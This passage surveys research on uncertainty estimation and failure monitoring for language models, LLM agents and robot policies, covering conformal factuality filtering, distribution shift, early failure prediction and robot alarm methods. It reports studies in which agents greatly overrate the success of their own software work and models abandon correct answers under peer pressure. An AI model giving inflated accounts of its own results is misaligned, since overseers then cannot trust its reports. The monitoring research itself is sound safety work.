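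In tests, two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answered 46% of questions from conversations, with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 59% of medical questions, with an average error rate of 13.8%. Because a stricter threshold can raise or lower the average loss, Lin and Dong can prove only that the error rate approaches the target as the calibration set grows. A method based on confidence limits provides a guarantee for a calibration set of limited size, but it answered six to seven percentage points fewer questions in these tests.

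### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer often mixes true and false claims, so withholding all of it wastes information. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the doubtful parts:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It writes five more answers, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it.
3. For each calibration answer, a person labels the claims, and the researchers find the lowest threshold that removes every false one.
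4. The conformal rule picks one of these thresholds. The system deletes the claims that score below it and merges the rest into a text.

In biographies, the system deleted about half of the claims, which raised the share of texts without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it deleted his date of birth and award nominations but kept his newspaper career. In answers to questions from Google searches, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share from 78% to 93%. Each dataset had only 50 labeled answers, half of them used for calibration, and the results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits.

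Stricter targets can leave nothing to read. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested claim removal on systems that search Wikipedia before answering. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna with a 95% target:

| Questions | Responses with any claims left | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 89% |

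Without filtering, 65% of the responses to Natural Questions, the set of Google searches, were fully supported. The filter helped, but it removed every claim from five out of six responses. An empty response counts as fully supported, so the system can meet a 95% target even though 11% of the remaining responses contain an unsupported claim.

An earlier test with GPT-4o-mini, in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), had a more extreme result. On HotpotQA, 97.2% of the responses counted as fully supported, but only 10.8% contained any claims. A response with no claims cannot contain an unsupported one, so the 2.8% that failed were all among those 10.8%. About a quarter of the responses that contained claims therefore had an unsupported claim.

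Small calibration sets explain some of the lost content. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time. With a 95% target, the conformal rule then uses the highest of the 30 scores as the threshold for every later response, so a single false claim with a high score can set it. The model that wrote the answers also supplied the labels, so the guarantee covers what the model labeled as supported, which may differ from what is true.

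*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to measure usefulness, by counting how often a filtered response still contains enough correct information to answer the question. It also reports that small models trained to judge entailment scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

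### A guarantee for the average question

Like any target for an average, these guarantees can hide a much higher error rate in one group. Suppose a medical system with a 10% guarantee receives 1,000 questions:

| Questions about | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Rare diseases | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The guarantee holds, but it doesn't help a patient with a rare disease. An engineer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group if each has enough labeled questions and the system can tell which group a new question belongs to. But *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee an error rate for each individual input without making assumptions about the data.

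### When deployment differs from calibration

The conformal proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. If the share of rare-disease questions rises from 20% to 60%, the medical system's error rate doubles to 20%, even though its performance on each group is unchanged.

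*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for a change in the mix of inputs by weighting the calibration examples. Each weight is the share of that kind of input in deployment divided by its share in calibration. If common diseases fall from 80% of cases to 40% and rare ones rise from 20% to 60%, common cases get a weight of 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5 and rare ones get 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The examples are then sorted by score, and the threshold is the score at which their running weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new input's weight. In an experiment on aircraft-wing noise, a shift reduced the share of prediction intervals that contained the true value from 90% to 82%, and weighting raised it to 91%.

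The researchers created that shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights. An operator has to estimate them from many deployment inputs, which don't need labels. The method also requires that the probability of each answer being right for a given kind of input stays the same between calibration and deployment. Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of examples, which is commonly estimated as (Σw)² ÷ Σw². In the medical example, this gives 500 for 1,000 calibration questions.

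Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not need to know what changed. They fix a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, for instance giving older examples less weight, and prove a limit on how far the success rate can fall below its target:

loss ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the data would change if example i and the new input traded places, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Suppose that 50 recent examples have a d of 0.02 and 49 old ones have a d of 0.2. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most 10.8 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only about 79%. Reducing the old examples' weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers the limit to 3.5 points. But nobody can measure d from a single new input, so an operator who wants a numerical guarantee has to assume how large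 the drift is.

Weighting can also fail when the model's behavior changes but the questions don't. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies language models calibrated while answering alone and then deployed where they read other agents' answers. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, a model often abandoned its own correct one. Reweighting the questions could not correct for this, because they were the same as before. Counting the other agents' answers as part of the input would not help either, because the calibration set contains no such inputs to give more weight to.

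Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold using feedback on which answers were wrong. Kotte proves that this can't guarantee the error rate under arbitrary shifts if the system gets feedback only on the questions it answers. A guarantee is possible if it gets feedback on every question, but then somebody has to check the questions it declined as well.

### Why an agent's steps are different

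An agent's steps are not exchangeable, because their order matters and each one depends on what came before. If an agent misreads a file at step 3, the mistake can affect every later step. Lin and colleagues point out that errors within a run are therefore correlated, and that calibrated confidence at each step does not give a calibrated probability that the whole run will succeed. Even if every step of a 50-step run had a guaranteed error rate of 1%, up to 50% of runs could contain at least one error.

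The agent's actions also affect the data it sees next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the usual correction for shift assumes the new mix of inputs does not depend on the calibration data, and considers cases where it does. A monitor can also change this data, because if an alarm makes the agent replan, its later steps will differ from those in the recorded runs used to set the threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further causes of shift in deployed systems, including model updates and users who adapt to earlier replies.

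Setting the threshold on whole runs, as Römer and colleagues do for robots, avoids the problem of dependence between steps. Suppose an engineer takes the highest uncertainty score from each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest. If new tasks come from the same source and the agent has not changed, a successful run has at most about a 10% chance of triggering any false alarm. This method does not guarantee a limit on the share of failures that the monitor misses.

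## Can an agent's failure be flagged before it finishes?

A language-model agent works through a task in steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as a web search or a shell command, and reads the result. A warning halfway through could prevent wasted steps and irreversible actions.

A run has more sources of uncertainty than a single answer. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, add them up:

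uncertainty of the run = uncertainty of the request + Σ (uncertainty of each action + uncertainty of each result)

The agent's token probabilities cover only its own actions, not the chance that a tool fails or that a web page is out of date. Early uncertainty can also be harmless. An agent booking a flight should be unsure about the dates until it asks the customer. If it guesses them instead, it may be confident throughout and book the wrong flight.

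Oh and colleagues averaged the usual uncertainty scores, token-probability scores and stated confidence, over whole runs of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.58 and 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.47 and 0.66 for Kimi-K2.5, depending on the score and the type of customer request.

### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

Calibrated confidence at each step does not determine how likely an agent's whole run is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. If errors at different steps are independent, all 20 steps are right in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of runs. If errors always occur together, so that a run is either right at every step or wrong at every step, the figure is 95%. If no run contains more than one error, the figure is zero, because runs average one error each and so every run must contain exactly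 one. A monitor that gives every step a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

Lin and colleagues set out the exact rule. If R is the chance that all T steps are right, then:

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q_t is the chance that step t is right *given that every earlier step was right*. When early mistakes cause later ones, q_t is higher than the overall success rate of step t, because the overall rate includes runs that had already gone wrong. Multiplying the overall rates would therefore underestimate the chance that every step is right.

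They measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. A planner computed the remaining distance to the goal after each step, and a step counted as wrong if it increased that distance. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the actual share of runs without a wrong step was 0.62. At 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27.

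A monitor usually has only the agent's stated confidence at each step, and overconfidence inflates the product of those confidences. In a separate test with chains of four questions, the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains when the stated confidences were multiplied. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence affected the estimate about ten times as much as the correlation did.

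The product rule also assumes that one wrong step ruins the run, but agents can recover. In the ALFWorld runs where Qwen3.5-9B made an error, the first error came about 35% of the way through, and the agent's average confidence in that action was 86%. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks probably contribute too, since they cause more errors and more failures.

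### Checking forecasts during a run

Lin and colleagues propose a measure for forecasts that an agent or monitor makes along the way, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint, for example after every step, the monitor estimates the chance that the *whole run* will succeed. The formula is that of the ordinary calibration error, but it compares the estimates in each bin with how the runs ended:

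TC-ECE = Σ (checkpoints in bin ÷ all checkpoints) × |share from successful runs − average estimate|

If the estimated chance of success is 80% at 50 checkpoints, and 30 of these belong to runs that eventually succeed, the gap in that bin is 0.2. Calculating the measure requires only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to label individual steps.

Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. When Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, its stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The TC-ECE was only 0.125, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled within the bins. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed average gap at each step.

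They also compared stated confidence with a baseline that knows only how many steps the agent has taken.

| Agent and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | TC-ECE, stated confidence | TC-ECE, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

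The difference in AUROC on HotpotQA is too small to be conclusive. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did, but it was too high at every step. Stated confidence therefore does not consistently rank runs better than the step number.

The step number predicts failure well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, so an agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. But all runs at the same step get the same score, so it can't help an operator choose which of them to stop. The early finishes also help explain Llama's AUROC of 0.29. Llama's average stated chance of success rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, while a growing share of the runs still going were ones that would fail.

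### Research agents know more at the end

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tracked uncertainty scores through much longer runs. They used five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. The agents could search Google and read web pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. They made eight runs on each of 646 questions:

- 200 from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web
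- 289 from its Chinese counterpart
- 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions

At every step, the agent stated a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four scores from its token probabilities. They then measured how well each score predicted a wrong final answer.

Stated confidence at the end of the run had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. It generally beat token probabilities and usually beat comparing the answers from all eight runs, although semantic entropy did better on HLE for both models tested that way.

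The scores were much weaker before the run ended. Halfway through, none had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

The wording of the confidence question may explain some of this, but it does not seem to be the main cause. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked how likely the *next action* was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. They found the same pattern with two prompts about the final answer, though they tested these with only one model on the two BrowseComp sets.

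The halfway point of a run is also unknown until the run ends. An agent at step 10 might finish at step 12 or step 80. These results show how information builds up over a run, not how well a monitor would perform if deployed as it stands.

### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to path switching, where the agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. In its first three searches, the agent looked for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate. Its confidence fell from 70% to 60% over these searches, and to 55% on a fourth, which combined the clues and led to Francis L. Bartels. The agent finished at 95%, but most of its earlier scores were for searches it later abandoned.

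The researchers counted these switches by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". A manual check showed that this method almost never flagged a switch wrongly but missed about a quarter of real switches. Even so, it found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of HLE runs.

Just before an agent's last switch, its confidence was almost unrelated to whether it would succeed, with a rank correlation below 0.15. Five steps after the switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Difficult questions could cause both more switching and less useful confidence, so Li and colleagues also split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how often the model solved each question:

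| Questions | Runs with a switch | AUROC just before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 95% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 86% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 64% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The increase appears in all three groups, so difficulty alone does not explain it. But a point five steps after the last switch is also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, so the data are consistent with the path-switching explanation but don't show how much of the increase comes from the switch itself. A live monitor also can't determine whether a switch is the last one.

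Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did better, with 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor. The experiment was small and used only one pair of models, but it suggests that an agent's behavior can show signs of trouble before its confidence does.

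### Restarting and interrupting

The final confidence scores were still far too high, averaging 65% with a calibration error of 0.34. But they ranked runs well enough for a high threshold to be useful. Flagging every run with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of flagged runs failed. Halfway through the runs, the same threshold caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of flagged runs failed, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all runs.

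Li and colleagues compared two existing ways to act on low confidence. *AUQ* interrupts the agent when its confidence drops below 80% and makes it reflect and plan again. *BrowseConf-Neg* lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts over and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, for both models tested and on all three question sets. Accuracy also kept rising as the researchers allowed more restarts, up to a total of ten runs.

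This is good evidence for research tasks, where the agent only reads web pages and a second attempt starts from the same position as the first. Restarting is a poor remedy once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, or a robot has broken something. The experiment also compares only one method of each kind, so interrupting an agent might work well with a better early signal.

Lin and colleagues describe the decision to intervene in terms of "intervention advantage", the expected value of intervening minus that of letting the agent continue. A high risk of failure doesn't justify intervening if the intervention is just as likely to fail. Suppose an agent solves one task in 5% of its runs and another in 50%. On the first task, an alarm will nearly always be right, but a restart has only a 5% chance of success. On the second, if the monitor detects a hopeless run, a restart has a 50% chance.

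Intervening can also do harm. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites a test in which a critic model predicted failures well on recorded runs but lowered the success rate when it could interrupt the agent, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

### Earlier warning on terminal tasks

An agent's confidence partway through a run is more useful on some tasks than on others. Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Between 20% and 70% of the way through a run, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. For GLM-4.7, it was 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 on the research questions.

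They suggest that this happens because commands have lasting effects. A bad edit to a file stays there unless the agent repairs it, whereas a failed search only wastes time. Agents also changed direction less often on the terminal tasks, in 50% of runs and about twice per run on average. The comparison can't separate this explanation from others, since these tasks also differ from the research questions in subject and length. For example, an agent may recognize a difficult programming task sooner than a difficult web search.

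### Combining the steps

Several methods combine the uncertainty of the steps in a run. *SAUP* gives each step a weight that depends on the agent's situation. *UProp* separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty that earlier decisions pass on to it. Li and colleagues point out that neither method's developers measured how well it predicts failure partway through a run.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, argue that the order of the steps is a poor guide to which ones matter. Their method, *RUPA*, links each step to earlier steps that it repeats, extends or responds to. It then computes:

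risk of a step = its own uncertainty + 0.7 × weighted average risk of the linked steps + 0.3 × average risk of the earlier steps, with recent ones counting more

A link's weight depends on its type and shrinks by a fifth with each additional step back. Links for repeated actions start at 0.95, and ordinary links to the preceding step start at 0.35. Repeating an action from three steps back gives a link weight of 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.61, which is more than the preceding step gets. These weights are then adjusted for how reliable each type of link is. The weighted average also reflects whether the agent has drifted from the original request.

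The table gives the AUROC for complete runs, averaged over τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA (questions that require tools and planning). *Tracer* is another method that combines signals from the whole run.

| Model | Token entropy | SAUP | UProp | Tracer | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
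| Gemma4-31B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

RUPA has the highest average for every model, but its lead over the next-best method is only 0.01 to 0.05. The choice of model matters much more, since plain token entropy on Gemma4-31B has a higher AUROC than RUPA on any of the other five models. The links seem to help, because replacing them with random ones lowered RUPA's average for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681.

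The claim of earlier warning rests on a test with MiniMax-M2.7. In that test, each method received only the beginning of a run on GAIA or Terminal-Bench 2. RUPA did better than the other methods, but they were weak, so its lead does not show that its warnings are reliable. Even with complete runs, RUPA scored only 0.74 on GAIA and 0.69 on Terminal-Bench 2.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, from Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run. They describe, for example, how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, and how the first and last steps look. A simple linear classifier turns them into a probability of success. These are AUROCs on three of its eight benchmarks:

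| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Token probabilities of the last step | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved more. On HLE, the calibration error fell from 0.66 for stated confidence to 0.03 with the method. On GAIA, a classifier trained on the other seven benchmarks had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.65. The method needs labeled runs. Zhang and colleagues tested it on finished runs, so the results don't conflict with the finding that early signals are weak. The most useful feature usually described the first or last step.

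### Difficult tasks or failing runs?

*Disentangling Task Difficulty* compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task to find out how much of an early predictor's AUROC comes from recognizing difficult tasks. The table shows its results for a predictor that reads the first few turns of coding runs by three Llama-3 models.

| Turns seen | AUROC, all tasks together | AUROC within a task |
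|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC within a task stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns, although it was 0.66 to 0.67 across all tasks together. Published monitors and probes on the models' activations were also weak early in a run. In a simulation with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only once the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to use the tokens on worked better.

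This casts doubt on some of the results for combined scores. On τ²-bench, a predictor that uses only the outcomes of an agent's *other* runs at the same task had a median AUROC of 0.855, and RUPA scored lower for five of its six models. Ma and colleagues did not report results within a task, so their scores may partly reflect which tasks are difficult. The same applies to the midway scores on TerminalBench.

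*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes on an agent's activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. The system checks the probes at several early rounds and sets the thresholds so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90%, passes every check. At that setting, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much compute as the best method with a single check. The agent has done very little after one round, so the probes may mostly detect that the task is too hard for the model. Detecting this is enough to save compute on hopeless tasks, but not to decide whether a restart would help.

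*EarlyEval* (2026) uses decision trees to predict the outcome of unfinished runs so that developers can test agents in fewer steps. It reportedly saves 13% to 26% of the steps with 89% to 97% accuracy. Recognizing difficulty is not a drawback for this purpose, because a developer who only wants to know how many tasks an agent solves doesn't need to know why a run will fail.

Some failures have a cause that is visible early. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) corrupted some of the information that tools returned to an agent. A simple classifier could predict many later failures from the first tool call, using features such as how many words the question and the result had in common. A monitor can observe an irrelevant search result at that point, but not a mistake that the agent will make at step 30.

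These studies therefore seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. SAUP, UProp and Holistic Trajectory Calibration mainly report results for finished runs, and the methods with early results mostly compare runs on different tasks. None of the studies shows that a monitor can reliably identify early on which of several ordinary attempts at the same task will fail.

### When an agent can judge its own result

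The final AUROC of 0.85 for research agents is surprisingly high. In *OpenHalDet*'s tests of single answers from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, stated confidence averaged an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64. Larger models may be better at judging their answers, but Zhang and colleagues also used large models, including GPT-4.1, and found much weaker results for stated confidence.

The type of task probably matters more. A BrowseComp question lists several conditions, so the answer is hard to find, but an agent that has a candidate can check it against each condition, while a model answering a trivia question from memory has nothing to check its answer against. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.79 on HLE, where a web search is less likely to settle whether an expert-level answer is right.

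The timing of the confidence estimate also matters. Oh and colleagues averaged confidence over the whole run, which mixes the final judgment with earlier, less informed ones. Li and colleagues cite a test on ALFWorld in which the final confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for the average over the run.

Closed frontier agents have judged their own software work poorly. They usually can't see the tests that decide whether it is correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files. After each run, the same model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

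| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have the same problem. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their finished programs by an average of 20 percentage points on ProgramBench, a software benchmark with hidden tests. Their estimates also barely correlated with the actual scores. This is worse for a monitor than overconfidence, because rescaling can't correct a poor ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that actually scored below 50%.

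Estimates made before a run starts are also too high. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so they could hardly distinguish one task from another. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that open models overestimated their success on terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 by 13 to 15 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On shorter coding problems, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most could rank the problems better than chance.

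Instructing the reviewing model to look for faults helps somewhat. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, an ordinary review gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of being correct. With the new instructions, that share fell to 45%.

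## Do monitors on robots give warning in time?

A learned robot policy turns camera images and readings from the robot's joints into movements. Engineers usually train it on demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through a task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", so one model can attempt many tasks. Researchers often test monitors on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5.

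Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran π0.5 with plans of 50 movements, and the robot carried out ten before planning again. Many policies also start each plan from random noise, so the same image can lead to different plans. A monitor can therefore compare successive plans, or several plans made at the same moment.

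### Detection times and false stops

Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed run, usually given as a fraction of the run's length or of the time limit. A false stop is an alarm in a run that would have succeeded. Many papers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 0.5.

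Detection times can mislead. Most researchers average them only over the failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the late or subtle ones can look fast. An alarm before the end of a run may also come after the damage. Suppose a robot drops a cup 30% of the way through a run and keeps grasping at the empty table until time runs out. An alarm at 60% counts as fairly early, even though it comes well after the drop. Few studies record when a run went wrong.

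### Plans that contradict each other

Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, has two parts. The first, STAC, compares successive plans:

1. The policy samples a batch of plans, the robot carries out a few movements, and the policy samples another batch.
2. Both batches cover some of the same future steps. STAC measures how much the planned movements differ over those steps.
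3. It adds up these differences from the start of the run.
4. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold that about 95% of earlier successful runs stayed below.

If a robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, the sum grows quickly. If the robot has stalled, its plans are consistent and the sum stays low. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Given the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, the model classifies the robot as failing or not. Sentinel raises an alarm if either the sum or the model signals a failure.

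The two parts catch different failures. In a simulated task, two robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. STAC caught 99% of the failures, after 14.7 seconds on average, while GPT-4o caught 69%, after 21.0 seconds. In other simulations, the robots mostly failed by stalling or drifting off course. STAC caught only 44% of these failures. The two parts together caught 93%, but the rate of false stops was seven percentage points higher. GPT-4o needed the video for this, because with only a single image it classified every successful run as a failure.

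On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The sample is small, so a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, learns only from successful runs. One of its two scores measures novelty by random network distillation, which uses two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the gap between the two networks' outputs, which is small for familiar scenes and usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

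The other score measures how scattered the planned movements are. The policy samples many plans, and the monitor sorts the planned positions at each future step into bins and computes their entropy. Variance would be a poor choice because a robot may have two good options. Suppose five of ten plans pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and five pass 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, but the entropy is only 0.69 nats. If the ten plans instead fall into ten neighboring bins 2 cm wide, the robot has no clear plan, and the entropy rises to 2.30 nats even though the standard deviation drops to 5.7 cm.

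FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.78 across five tasks, two of them on real robots, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, the best earlier method in the comparison. FAIL-Detect also scores novelty. It trains a model to convert observations from successful runs into random noise, and treats a new observation as suspicious if the resulting noise vector is unusually long.

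FIPER's results depend heavily on the alarm threshold. At the setting with the best time-weighted accuracy, it caught 91% of failures, with the average alarm at 30% of the time limit, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. A stricter threshold, which comes with a conformal guarantee on false stops, reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs. However, it caught only 72% of failures, and the average alarm came later, at 47% of the time limit.

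### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier on runs of a VLA labeled as successes or failures. The classifier reads the policy's internal features and estimates the likelihood that the task will fail. It raises an alarm when this estimate crosses a conformal threshold. The classifier is meant to work on tasks absent from its training data, on the theory that a VLA represents failure similarly across tasks.

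The drawback is that engineers have to collect examples of failures. Robots can break things when they fail, and the collected failures may not resemble later ones.

### Small changes to the policy's weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, build a cheap substitute for an ensemble. They add small random changes to the weights of a trained policy, which gives several slightly different policies:

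changed weights = W + (σ ÷ √d) × A Bᵀ

Here W is one of the policy's weight matrices, d is the number of its inputs, and σ sets the size of the change. A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, so each changed copy takes little memory. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It makes four changed copies at the start of a run and keeps them until the end.
2. At each planning step, the original policy and the four copies plan from the same image and the same starting noise.
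3. The score is the variance between the five plans, averaged over the most recent planning steps.
4. The robot always follows the original policy's plan.

Because the starting noise is the same, any disagreement comes from the changed weights. The idea is that demonstrations constrain the policy's behavior in familiar situations, so small changes to the weights should have little effect there and a larger effect in unfamiliar ones.

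Lee and Har tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that changes the positions of objects, their appearance or the background. In one typical failure, the robot picked up the bowl correctly and then put it where the plate had been during training. The table summarizes 6,000 runs of π0.5 on 12 altered task suites. "Repeated sampling" is the variance between five plans that the unchanged policy generates from different starting noise.

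| Score | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest suite | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.36–0.95 | 0.568 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.54–0.97 | 0.630 |
| Entropy of plans | 0.843 | 0.43–0.95 | 0.706 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.814 | 0.48–0.95 | 0.712 |
| Changed weights | 0.866 | 0.64–0.96 | 0.760 |

Changing the weights gave a higher AUROC than repeated sampling on every suite. Its advantage over the entropy of plans is less clear, since entropy did better on six of the 12 suites. The two novelty scores, in the first two rows, vary widely from suite to suite. Lee and Har say this is because successful runs also look unfamiliar when someone has changed the scene.

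The changed weights gave the better ranking but later warnings. On the ten suites where both methods worked well enough to report a detection time, repeated sampling raised its alarms 49% of the way through a failed run on average, compared with 57% for the changed weights.

Choosing σ takes labeled failures, although Lee and Har call the method training-free. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.1 for a version of π0.5 on a real arm. On that arm, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40 in the 30 runs used for tuning. In the final test, the arm had learned to pick up a green cup and was given a black one. Random network distillation did best, with an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for changing the weights. Novelty may track failure more closely when a test has only one task and one change.

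### A probe that warns too often

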